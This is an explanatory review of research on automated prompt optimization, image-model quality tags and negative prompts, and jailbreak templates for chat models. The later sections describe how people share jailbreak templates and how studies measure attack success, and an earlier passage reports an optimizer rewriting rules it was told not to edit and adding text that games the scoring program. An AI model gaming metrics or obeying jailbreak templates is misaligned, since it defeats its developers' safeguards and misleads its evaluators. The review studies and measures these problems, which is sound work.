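Citing sources and declining to answer did not lower the scores of Han and Kim's optimizers once the model had enough room. A requirement that directly lowers the target metric is a harder case. In *SPLICE*, a paper from Amazon, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B label the sentiment of movie review snippets. They added seven fixed rules to the prompt, one of which was to escalate any snippet that mentioned "film" or "movie" instead of labeling it. About a quarter of the snippets contained one of those words. The target metric counted only correct labels, so the model got no credit for a snippet when it obeyed this rule.

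When the optimizer could edit the rules, it gained about 10 points more on the target metric than when they were frozen, but it did about 17 points worse on a score that also counted obeying the rules. It left the rules that didn't lower the target metric unchanged. Adding "do not edit" to the prompt didn't stop it from changing the one that did.

Freezing the escalation rule's wording helped only partly. The model followed the rule 96.5% of the time with the original prompt and 66.8% with the optimized one. Edits elsewhere in the prompt had weakened the rule's effect, but Acharya and colleagues don't know which edits. Developers therefore have to test the model's behavior after optimization, because they can't reliably predict it from the prompt's text.

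### Null results on stronger models

Most of these gains came from small models or models that weren't reasoning at length. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, November 2026) tested optimizers on two models with reasoning turned on, qwen3.8-flash and gpt-6. It compared the unoptimized prompt with the results of GEPA, ESPO (a newer optimizer) and two of Yang and Li's own methods.

On qwen3.8-flash, no optimizer improved scores significantly. In a financial analysis task, the original prompt scored 0.667 out of 1, and GEPA's result was 0.002 higher than its baseline, well within the variation between repeated runs. One of Yang and Li's own methods, which started from rules about the model's supposed weaknesses, did much worse: its score fell to about 0.13 in three of five runs.

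These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The main tests used only 20 examples, so each answer changed accuracy by 5 points and a moderate gain could have gone unnoticed. Each search was normally limited to 8 scored examples, compared with thousands in GEPA's original runs, so a longer search might have found a gain.

Their larger test is more convincing. On 190 PhD-level science questions, five methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA rejected every revision it tried in 28 rounds. On 30 extremely hard exam questions, every method got two or three right. GEPA had written rules about chemical notation and physics into its prompt, but they didn't help. On the AIME, the model solved all 60 problems, so its score could not improve.

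The exception was GEPA on gpt-6, which raised the financial analysis score from 0.70 to 0.84. The new prompt contained a block of style rules with the exact summary format and field names that earned points from the scoring program, and a warning that violations would lose points. GEPA had derived these rules from feedback on failed answers. When Yang and Li deleted the block, the score fell by 0.035, about a quarter of the gain. They attribute the rest to clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of calculations.

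They describe the quarter as gaming the scoring rule. That seems right if the format matters only for scoring. But if the user needs the summary in that form, the original prompt left out a requirement and the optimizer supplied it. The score would be the same in either case. This result also rests on the small test set, and ESPO, which adopts a new prompt only after extra checks, produced no improvement on the same task.

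Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran a much larger test of six optimizers on eight models, with 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the final score. The starting prompt gave the position and a list of legal moves, and used one sentence to ask for the best move. The table shows the four text-writing models with the highest starting scores.

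| Model | Tokens written per move | Starting prompt (%) | Best optimizer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9 | 32.7 |

No optimizer raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model that ran at a low reasoning setting. Two searches returned the original prompt, and a third, which only added worked examples, lowered the score to 23.2%. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer, and none of those four wrote much before answering. The two models that reasoned at length, Luna and Muse Spark, showed no significant gain. A prompt that encourages reasoning helps less when the model already reasons, and the same may be true of chess advice such as checking forcing moves first. But GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku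 4.5 also answered almost at once and didn't improve.

The smaller gains call for some caution because the significance tests compared three runs on the same puzzles. Dobariya and Kumar drew a mistaken conclusion about rudeness from tests with the same weakness. Flash Lite's gain of 42 puzzles is almost certainly real, but DeepSeek's gain of ten is less certain.

### What search can fix

Yang and Li distinguish three reasons why a model falls short of a perfect score: it lacks knowledge, it lacks room for its output, or it misreads the format or the instructions. They argue that a better prompt can fix only the third.

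The evidence fits this fairly well. GEPA's chemistry rules didn't make up for missing knowledge. When Yang and Li limited the output to 150 tokens, every method scored close to the minimum. In Han and Kim's study, prompts that used up the space made the shortage worse, and raising the limit fixed it.

Optimizers can, however, produce large gains when a model has been misreading its instructions. In results that Acharya and colleagues collected, GEPA raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on Big-Bench Hard from 26% to 92%, but its score on PhD-level science questions only from 65% to 68%. No prompt could teach a model two thirds of a test's content, so on Big-Bench Hard the model had most likely been losing points for the form of its answers. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, had GPT-4o mini judge whether pieces of code contained mistakes. With a basic prompt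 it was right 37% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, and MIPROv2 raised that to 74%.

Agrawal and colleagues showed how easily a model's answer format can break. They ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 mini fail. The prompt it found kept the original instructions and added a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. The model had started ending most of its replies with the placeholder "final answer" from the format instruction instead of the actual answer.

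Written reasoning doesn't clearly belong to any of Yang and Li's categories. On HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the facts, and it did better with a prompt that got it to work through them. Prompting models to reason this way may once have been the main benefit of automated search. Developers now build reasoning into models, which would explain why the optimizer's lead in Itoku and colleagues' study almost disappeared when Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think before answering.

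Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, give a statistical account of why search fails on some tasks. Suppose an optimizer tries $N$ prompts on one question, $M$ times each, and prompt $n$ leads to the right answer with probability $p_n$. The variance of the measured scores is, on average,

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{L}{M}+V,$$

where $L$ is the average of $p_n(1-p_n)$ over the prompts and $V$ is the variance of the $p_n$ themselves. The first part is luck in the model's answers, and the second is the real difference between prompts. If luck is much larger, the optimizer is mostly choosing at random.

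Testing prompts on more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it can also shrink the real differences between their average scores. If one prompt helps with geometry and hurts with algebra, and another does the opposite, their averages will be nearly equal. Gao and colleagues found this pattern on AIME problems. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others. Consistent with this, GEPA raised a small Qwen model's score on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1%, but left its AIME 2025 score at 47%.

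To fix this, they searched using only the few questions on which prompts' scores differ most. With two problems from AIME 2024, the search produced a prompt that raised the same model's score on AIME 2025 to 54.0%, and on AIME 2026 from 54.4% to 62.2%. That pair was the best of several small subsets they tried, and one of the others lowered scores, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

In this search, too, the winning prompt asked for more written reasoning. It told the model to write down its raw thoughts, including doubts, dead ends and intermediate calculations. GEPA's prompt contained detailed advice about fixed-length line segments, apparently taken from one of the training problems.

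### Do optimized prompts transfer?

A prompt that works only on the model it was made for has to be replaced with every new release. Agrawal and colleagues reported that prompts GEPA had made for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved by optimizing prompts for GPT-4.1 mini directly. Gao and colleagues' prompt also improved the results of a larger model in the same family as the one it was made for.

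Results were more mixed in the chess study. Lesort and colleagues tested prompts optimized for seven models on other models, and in 49 pairings the average score rose 31 times, fell 16 times and stayed the same twice. The prompt made for Jev 1.13, a program that picks from the legal moves without writing text, raised the scores of all seven other models. It improved DeepSeek V4 Pro's score more than any prompt optimized for DeepSeek did. The prompt behind Flash Lite's big improvement lowered the scores of five of the seven others. It consisted mostly of worked examples, which may suit one particular model better than general advice does.

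Lemos and colleagues optimized a prompt for routing users' requests to the right program, raising accuracy from 85% to 90%. They hoped the optimized prompt would let a cheaper model do the job, but it didn't improve the cheaper model.

Transfer between tasks looks harder. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play short games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and found that their moves were not significantly better. Solving a puzzle means finding a winning tactic that is known to exist, while most positions in a game contain none.

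In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked for patterns in nearly 20,000 edits that MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA made. In the MIPROv2 logs, adding reminders such as "make sure to" was associated with a 10-point loss on math problems. Asking for brevity was associated with an 8-point loss on logic puzzles, perhaps because it cut the reasoning short. Edits that told the model to monitor its own thinking were associated with a 6-point gain on tasks that require following a sequence of steps.

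These correlations may not be causal, because an optimizer may add reminders when a prompt is already doing badly. The math result also comes mainly from one set of easy problems, where scores were already so high that they had much more room to fall than to rise. Still, the results don't support the claim, common in prompting lore, that a single edit can improve prompts for every task.

### What would count as a fair win today

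Convincing evidence that search beats hand-written prompts would have to come from a current model with reasoning turned on and a high output limit. Someone who understands the task and knows what the scoring program accepts should write the baseline prompt, including a few worked examples if the optimizer may use them. Otherwise the search gets credit for explaining the format or asking the model to think.

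*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) comes close to this kind of comparison, though it uses the older GPT-4o mini. It has 200 held-out test questions for each of six tasks and compares methods question by question, correcting for the number of comparisons. An optimizer that revised the prompt after reading its failures averaged about 74%, no better than the plain prompt's 74.5%. Giving the model the five most similar solved examples for each question averaged up to 78.3%. The optimizer had instructions to preserve the output format, which for some tasks was a bare answer, so it may have been unable to add written reasoning. GPT-4o mini also wrote the prompt revisions itself, and the search lasted only three rounds.

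The number of test questions matters even more when the expected gain is small. If two prompts lead to different results on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy over $n$ questions is about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$. It then takes about 440 questions for a gain of 3 points to equal two standard errors. The reported gain should also be the average over several searches, not the gain from the best search.

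The old and new prompts should run on the same day, with a check on which model is answering. Yang and Li sent the same prompt to the same service twice within 48 hours, and accuracy on their science questions fell from 87% to 65%. They traced the drop to a change on the provider's side. Someone who tested the old prompt before the change and the new one after it could have mistaken this 22-point drop for an effect of the new prompt. Another service had passed some of their requests to a different model during outages without notice.

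Finally, the report of a win should cover the requirements that the metric leaves out and give the score after removing any text that merely restates the scoring rule. None of these studies meets all of these conditions on a leading model, so it is still unclear whether search can beat a careful human prompt there. The case for search is stronger with cheap models. After optimization, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved more chess puzzles than GPT-5.6 Luna. With the starting prompt, Luna had cost about ten times as much per move. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger model that wrote the new prompts, solved 55% without optimization, but it cost more than fifty times as much per move as Flash Lite.

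## Quality keywords and negative prompts for image models

People who make pictures with AI have their own prompting lore. They add phrases such as "masterpiece" or "trending on artstation" to their description of the picture. Many also paste a list of faults, such as "blurry, extra limbs, bad anatomy", into a separate box, the negative prompt, which is for things the picture should not contain.

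Users developed both habits while prompting diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. It estimates the noise, removes some of it and repeats this on the result, usually 20 to 50 times. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones add detail. A text encoder (often CLIP) turns the prompt into numbers, and "cross-attention" layers link each word to the parts of the picture where it applies.

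The prompt takes the place of a caption, so it should read like one. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas prompting best practices* recommends this because, it says, image models can't reason or interpret commands.

### Why quality keywords work

If captions with the word "masterpiece" usually came with attractive pictures, using the word in a prompt will steer the model toward similar pictures. CLIP learned such words because they are common in captions people write, according to *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, an article by the developer of a popular family of models for drawing cartoon characters.

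Some developers put quality words in the captions on purpose. NovelAI, whose models mostly draw anime, tells users in NovelAI's *Image Generation Basics & Prompt Basics* that adding its quality tags "will pull higher quality data". By default, its software adds some of them to every prompt. NovelAI's *Add Quality Tags Toggle* lists them for each model:

| Model | Tags added |
|---|---|
| Anime V1 | masterpiece, best quality |
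| Anime V2 | very aesthetic, best quality, absurdres |
| Anime V3 | best quality, amazing quality, very aesthetic, absurdres |
| V4 Full | no text, best quality, very aesthetic, absurdres |
| V4.5 Full | location, very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text |
| V5 Full (standard) | very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text |

NovelAI's quality tags changed with every version. "Masterpiece" disappeared after V1 and came back in V4.5, so a user who kept typing it in between was following a rule the company had dropped. The company's own advice can also go out of date, as *Tagging* marks "masterpiece" as a tag for V4.5 only, although V5 adds it by default.

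The keyword "absurdres" has a definite meaning. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous user guide, traces it to Danbooru, an anime picture site that applies the label to images at least 3,200 pixels wide or 2,400 pixels tall.

Quality words also add other traits that the good pictures shared. NovelAI warns that its quality tags may bias the model toward anime characters, and its *Tutorial* suggests turning the tags off or weakening them for a particular art style. Pony Diffusion's developer saw a similar problem on picture sites, where users vote for content as well as quality and give higher scores to explicit images and favorite characters. A model that learns "good" from these votes also learns some of those preferences.

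To avoid this, the developer rated about 20,000 pictures by hand and trained a small program to predict the ratings. The program then scored the whole collection, and the scores went into the captions as tags. In earlier versions of Pony Diffusion, the best pictures simply got the tag "score_9".

For V6, the developer wanted to let users ask for pictures above a given standard. Captions for the best pictures began with a string of six tags, running from "score_9" and "score_8_up" down to "score_4_up". Captions for slightly worse pictures began with "score_8", then "score_7_up" and so on. But the model learned to associate good pictures with the whole string instead of its parts. The developer noticed this more than halfway through a training run of about three months and did not fix it.

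The score tags work because they were in the captions used to train the model. *Pony Diffusion V6*, the developer's page for the model, tells users to start with the full string because "score_9" alone has a much weaker effect. It also says that V6 doesn't need "masterpiece" or "hd". The reverse should hold for most other models, because score tags have little effect on a model whose training captions didn't include them.

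Artists' names work in much the same way. AstraliteHeart, Pony Diffusion's developer, calls them potent and says they introduce "a strong quality bias", but left them out of the training captions so that the model would not copy other people's styles. A prompt that relies on an artist's name therefore has little reason to work on Pony Diffusion, though the name may still have some effect because V6 builds on SDXL, a general image model with its own training.

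Putting a tag in the captions doesn't guarantee that it will work, however. Pony V7 also had score tags, but *Long path to V7 and beyond* reports that they could no longer override the rest of the prompt. This version used T5 as its text encoder instead of CLIP. The developer has no definite explanation, but suspects that the model didn't learn to separate style from content. For example, the word "portrait" produced a photographic style even when the prompt specified another style. The model card, *Pony V7*, warns that "score_9" may not improve results for some prompts.

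### Searching for better keywords

A keyword can have a real effect without being the best choice. In *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022) used a genetic algorithm to search for the best set of up to 15 keywords for Stable Diffusion, an open image model. They took the 100 most popular keywords from its Discord server, and the algorithm combined good sets and made small random changes to them.

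The search began with two sets, an empty one and the 15 most popular keywords. In each round, the program took the two highest-ranked sets, swapped part of one with part of the other, and gave each keyword a 1% chance of being added or dropped. Crowd workers then compared groups of four pictures made from the same description with different keywords and chose the more attractive group. The search tried 56 sets on 60 descriptions, and the researchers set aside 12 other descriptions to check the results. The table gives average ranks, where 56 is the best possible.

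| Keywords | 60 descriptions used in the search | 12 new descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 15 most popular | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Best set found | 43.6 | 38.0 |

The winning set lost some of its lead on the new descriptions, as expected from selection noise, but it still ranked far above the popular set. Users were right that keywords made pictures more attractive, but they hadn't found the best combination.

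The ranks don't show how much better the pictures were. The program built new sets from earlier winners, so many of the 56 were probably similar to each other. If thirty similar sets are each slightly better than the popular one, its rank drops by thirty places.

The most important keyword was "colorful background". That makes sense when workers are choosing the prettier picture, but the keyword wouldn't suit someone who wanted a plain background. The winning set also contained "trending on artstation", although Pavlichenko and Ustalov found that the most widely used keywords were not the most important. It may simply have carried over from the popular set.

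A fixed set of keywords can't suit every picture, so Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a program called Promptist to rewrite each prompt separately. They started with GPT-2, a small language model, and had it imitate 90,000 prompts from Lexica, an online gallery. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the program's rewrites based on the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from them.

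The reward combined an automatic score for beauty with a penalty for straying from the user's request. If $s$ is the similarity that CLIP finds between the picture and the original prompt, the second part is

$$\min(20s-5.6,\;0).$$

There is no penalty when $s$ is at least 0.28. At 0.26 the penalty is 0.4 points, so a rewrite that makes the picture more beautiful but a little less faithful can still score higher overall.

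On prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, the average beauty score was 5.47 for plain descriptions, 5.87 with the users' own keywords and 6.26 with Promptist. Imitation alone reached 6.15. The users' prompts were also a fairly weak comparison. Hao and colleagues had noticed that prompts from Lexica worked better than DiffusionDB's and chose them for training. On a later version of Stable Diffusion, Promptist scored 0.24 points higher in total reward than people's prompts from DiffusionDB, but only 0.10 higher than those from Lexica.

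These scores come from the same automatic measure that Promptist was trained to raise. Three people compared the pictures and generally preferred Promptist's to those made from the plain descriptions, but its advantage over human-engineered prompts was smaller.

The beauty score relies on CLIP, and *Long path to V7 and beyond* describes cases where CLIP rates the look of a picture differently than people do. Pony Diffusion's developer partly blames CLIP for the odd contrast and plastic-looking shading in much early AI art. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) nevertheless uses the same reward as Promptist.

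Promptist used the kinds of keywords that users already added to their prompts. Given "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", it added "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation", which combines an artist's name with other common keywords. Its strength was choosing keywords to suit the prompt. Hao and colleagues also tried six fixed combinations of common keywords on captions of everyday photographs. The plain captions had an average reward of −0.38, the six combinations ranged from −0.41 to −0.20, and Promptist reached 0.10.

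### How a negative prompt works

Image models handle the word "not" badly. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "A portrait of a friendly monster, not scary", which typically still produces a scary monster. AWS tells users to avoid "no", "not" and "without". Training captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so naming an object tends to add it to the image, even after "no". NovelAI's "no text" is presumably an exception because the company used that phrase as a tag.

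A negative prompt gets around this by using arithmetic instead of grammar. It is a modification of classifier-free guidance, a standard way of making a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes one noise estimate with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them. To use a negative prompt, the software puts it in place of the empty one:

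$$\text{final estimate}=(1+w)\times\text{estimate for the prompt}-w\times\text{estimate for the negative prompt}$$

The number $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. A real estimate contains thousands of numbers, but the effect is easier to see with a single feature, such as glasses on a face. Suppose $w=7$ and the estimate for the prompt contains the feature at a strength of 1.0.

- With an empty negative prompt, the second estimate might be 0.2. The final value is $8\times1.0-7\times0.2=6.6$, so guidance greatly strengthens the glasses.
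- With "glasses" as the negative prompt, the second estimate might be 0.9. The final value is $8\times1.0-7\times0.9=1.7$.

In this example, the negative prompt removes most of the boost from guidance, but the final value is still above the original 1.0. The second estimate has to be larger to push the picture away from glasses. At 1.2, for example, the final value would be −0.4. The effect of a negative prompt therefore depends on how strongly both prompts bring out the feature at each step, so it doesn't work like a ban.

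### When negative prompts act

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when negative prompts take effect. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and looked at its cross-attention maps, which show where in the picture each word applies. In a picture of a woman, attention for the word "glasses" centered on her head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

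Across ten pairs of prompts, with ten random starts each, the influence of nouns in the negative prompt peaked at about step 5, while adjectives reached their full influence at about step 10.

The delay occurs because the two estimates are combined only by subtraction. The negative prompt's estimate depends on the unfinished picture and not on the ordinary prompt, so it can't place "glasses" correctly until the picture contains a face. After that, both estimates contain glasses in the same place, and the subtraction cancels them. In one failed attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative prompt didn't reach the right corner until step 8, when the plant was nearly finished.

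A negative prompt can add what it is meant to exclude if there is nothing to cancel yet. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that would otherwise have had none.

They explain this with the example of a tower in an empty sky. Subtracting a tower shape from an even background leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding one would. The model's ordinary estimate then begins to turn the mark into a tower. The negative prompt holds this back while it stays on, but if the user drops it after a few steps, the tower keeps forming because each noise estimate is very similar to the one before. Most users leave the negative prompt on throughout, so they shouldn't see this effect.

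Leaving a negative prompt on throughout can disturb the image's layout, which the early steps settle. Ban and colleagues therefore tried using it only from step 5 to step 15. They ran 6,000 prompts with five random starts each and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can analyze pictures, judge the results.

The unwanted object disappeared in 63.5% of cases when the negative prompt was on at every step and in 54.2% when it was on for the shorter period, but the shorter period kept the picture closer to the original in about 83% of comparisons. (The caption of the published table seems to swap the two removal rates, but the ratio in the same table fits only the order given here.) So even a negative prompt that names one object and stays on throughout fails more than a third of the time.

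### Long lists of faults

These findings support naming something unwanted in the negative prompt after seeing it in a picture, more than they support copying long lists from other users. A list that includes "extra limbs" has no limbs to cancel in a picture of an empty beach, but it may still change the picture because it replaces the empty prompt in the formula at every step.

A word in the negative prompt also works only if the model has learned what it means. The lowest score tag in Pony Diffusion V6 is score_4, so *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion* says putting the low tags in the negative prompt won't steer the model away from really bad pictures. By the same reasoning, an odd-looking entry may be sensible. *NovelAI Diffusion V3* recommends the negative tag "@_@" to improve the eyes, which could work because it's a real Danbooru tag, though the guide reports no controlled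 test.

Some evidence suggests that general lists of faults can help. Nguyen and colleagues gave PixArt-α, a many-step model, a negative prompt with entries such as "worst quality", "blurry" and "bad anatomy". The average on an automatic score that predicts people's preferences rose from 29.07 to 30.42. The score rose by 2.04 points for anime but didn't change for photographs.

Ogezi and Shi (2024), in *Optimizing Negative Prompts for Enhanced Aesthetics and Fidelity in Text-To-Image Generation*, tried to automate the writing of negative prompts. They first trained their program, NegOpt, to imitate users' negative prompts from about 5,200 popular posts on Playground AI, a picture-making site. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that gave most weight to beauty. They tested it on about 290 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2. People ranked the pictures from six methods,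 with 1 as the best rank.

| Negative prompt | Inception Score | Beauty score | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58 | 6.08 | 3.42 |
| Written by the user | 6.82 | 6.28 | 2.96 |
| NegOpt, imitation only | 7.16 | 6.28 | 2.82 |
| NegOpt, reinforcement learning only | 6.98 | 5.76 | 3.94 |
| NegOpt, both stages | 7.08 | 6.30 | 2.90 |

Ogezi and Shi report that NegOpt raised the Inception Score, an automatic measure of how clear and varied the pictures are, by about 25% compared with using no negative prompt. The users' own negative prompts raised it by 22%, and NegOpt's lead over them was only about 4%. Its lead in the human ranking was 0.06 places out of six, and without a margin of error, we can't tell whether that difference is due to chance.

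The reinforcement learning stage, which is the actual search, seems to have added almost nothing. People ranked the full version of NegOpt slightly below the version that only imitated users, and they ranked reinforcement learning without imitation below using no negative prompt. For a portrait in the style of several named artists, the version without imitation put three of those artists in the negative prompt, steering the image model away from part of what the user had asked for.

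In the published examples, NegOpt wrote the same list for a charcoal drawing of a wolf and a portrait of a woman, including "deformed hands", "twisted fingers", "big hair" and "extra limb". For an elven cottage, it added "poorly drawn hands". The user who wanted the wolf had written only "multiple heads, multiple wolfs, close up". NegOpt had learned a long, all-purpose list much like the ones that users copy. Pasting the same list into every prompt would have been a useful baseline, since it might have done just as well.

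Ogezi and Shi also tested Promptist, which came last, with an average human rank of 4.96. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 32.2 without Promptist to 20.5 with it. That is a very large drop for a few extra keywords, so something may have gone wrong in the test. But Promptist had also been trained on an earlier version of Stable Diffusion with a different text encoder, and many of the test prompts were already full of keywords, so its additions had little chance to help.

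### Models without ordinary guidance

Negative prompts depend on the second estimate in the guidance formula, which some newer models don't use. Developers make image models faster through distillation, in which they train a new model to produce in one or a few steps what the original produced in many. These fast models usually run with guidance off ($w=0$). The formula then reduces to the estimate for the prompt, so the negative prompt has no effect.

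Turning guidance on doesn't solve the problem. In a model with many steps, each subtraction makes a small correction, and later steps can smooth out the result. A one-step model goes straight from noise to a finished picture, so the ordinary prompt and the negative prompt produce two pictures that may differ almost everywhere, and subtracting one from the other leaves a damaged blend.

Flux-Dev takes about 25 steps, but its developers trained it to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single estimate, so it has no second estimate for a negative prompt to replace.

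Nguyen and colleagues moved the subtraction inside the model. Their method, Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA), subtracts a fraction of the negative prompt's cross-attention output from that of the ordinary prompt. They tested it with a few prompts, such as "A photo of a person" with the negative prompt "male", and generated 100 pictures with each model. The table shows the percentage of pictures without the unwanted feature.

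| Model | Steps | No negative prompt | Ordinary guidance | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux-Schnell | 1 | 44 | 0 | 99 |
| Flux-Schnell | 4 | 23 | 30 | 100 |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 27 | 25 | 100 |
| SDXL-LCM | 4 | 43 | 14 | 97 |

NASA added about 2% to the computation, while ordinary guidance doubles it. But the method works much better for removing a named feature than for improving pictures in general. Across eight one-step models, using NASA with a general list of faults raised the preference score by between 0.01 and 0.64 points, and by less than 0.2 on all but one.

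The removal rates also don't measure what happens to the rest of the picture. In *Normalized Attention Guidance*, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) found that NASA produced unnatural textures and broken images on Flux-Schnell, even at a low strength. They were promoting a rival method, NAG, but their explanation, that nothing in NASA limits the size of the subtraction, is plausible.

NAG also works on the model's attention, but with a safeguard. If $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are the attention outputs for the two prompts and $\phi$ sets the strength, it begins with

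$$Z^+ + \phi\,(Z^+-Z^-).$$

This exaggerates the difference between the two, as ordinary guidance does. NAG then scales down any value that has grown too large compared with $Z^+$ and blends the result with $Z^+$, so that it stays close to what the model can turn into a normal picture.

Chen and colleagues tested NAG on seven models, including Flux-Dev and several that take eight steps or fewer, using the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry". All seven models improved on every measure, including an automatic estimate of human preference, which rose from 1.029 to 1.099 for Flux-Schnell and from 1.066 to 1.166 for Flux-Dev. Users need to know whether their software includes a method like NAG, because without one a negative prompt may do nothing in these models.

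### What current models still use

Quality keywords remain in use where developers keep training models on them. NovelAI's V5 adds "very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text" by default, so users no longer have to learn the tags from a forum. It also offers a lighter version with "amazing quality" in place of "masterpiece".

Not everyone wants quality tags. In *Pony scoring system concerns*, shiboishi complained that score tags in a newer model overpowered the artist tags and spoiled the shading. According to shiboishi, good anatomy and composition had become tied to the high-score tags, so users couldn't get either without also getting a generic look. That is one user's impression, but it fits NovelAI's advice to turn quality tags off for particular art styles.

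Other developers are moving toward ordinary description. *Pony V7* recommends describing the picture factually and then describing its style, and it warns that the special tags are weaker than before. Negative prompts have also become less necessary for some models. Pony Diffusion V6 already needed none in most cases, although its developer admits that it sometimes draws fake signatures that are hard to remove even with a negative prompt.

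Evidence on the largest general-purpose image models of 2026 is thin. AWS recommends describing the subject, setting, lighting and camera position, all things a caption would mention. A phrase such as "soft window light from the left" describes something in the picture the user wants. The word "masterpiece" helps only if the developers or caption writers gave it a meaning.

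## Jailbreak templates

NovelAI and the developer of Pony Diffusion trained their image models to respond to certain keywords, so some of the lore about those words was true by design. Jailbreak templates are reusable texts meant to make a chat model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Chat model developers, by contrast, try to stop these templates from working, and they have a reason to do so once a template becomes popular.

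### Who shares templates

In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been trying to make language models break their rules (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They included professors, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses) and an inventory worker at a weed farm. Many said they did it out of curiosity or for fun, and some hoped to make the models safer. They adapted each other's prompts and were careful to credit the inventors. When asked what they called the activity, three answered "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting".

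Inie and colleagues chose the term "red teaming", which in security means attacking a system to find its weak points. By their own account, none of the 28 participants wanted to do harm. But the researchers recruited people who posted openly and asked them to suggest others, which would miss anyone with worse intentions who kept quiet.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that had shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active shared 36 templates in 250 days.

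Shen and colleagues then grouped templates with similar wording into 131 families. Most families were small, and people shared versions of them for about 42 days on average, compared with about 208 days for the 11 largest. Shen and colleagues suggest that the largest families spread because they worked. That is plausible, but a family with forty versions will nearly always span more time than one with two. The dates also show only how long people shared a template, which may differ from how long it worked.

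Templates grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users may have been adding instructions whenever an old template failed, without testing which parts mattered.

### Votes and missing refusals

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that collected templates and ranked them by users' votes for those that worked and against those that didn't. These votes are better evidence than a single screenshot because they include failures. But users had tried different questions on different dates, and an old vote still counted after a model update unless the voter changed it.

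Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers. As with other prompting tricks, this needs a baseline. Shen and colleagues tested 55 templates from the largest families on 390 questions, and GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time on average with a template and 41% without one. Well over half of the apparent success would therefore have occurred without the templates. On some topics, such as political lobbying, templates made answers less likely, because some led the model to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered.

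A bigger problem was that many studies counted any reply that didn't explicitly refuse as an answer, even if it was vague or nonsensical. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper that reported 43% success against GPT-4 with a very simple technique and printed the start of a reply that seemed to contain dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full replies contained nothing anyone could use.

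The test questions were often poor as well. One popular set of 520 included 24 that asked for essentially the same thing. Other sets included questions that nobody could answer, or that models answered without a jailbreak.

### What StrongREJECT measured

Souly and colleagues built a replacement called StrongREJECT. It has 313 questions that the major models refused, with answers that a person could find online within an hour, so that graders could check them. A language model judges whether each reply refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the program calculates

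$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Suppose a reply doesn't refuse but is rated only 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing. Those ratings are converted to 0.25 and 0.5, and the reply's score is their average, 0.375. A grader that checked only for refusals would give it 1.

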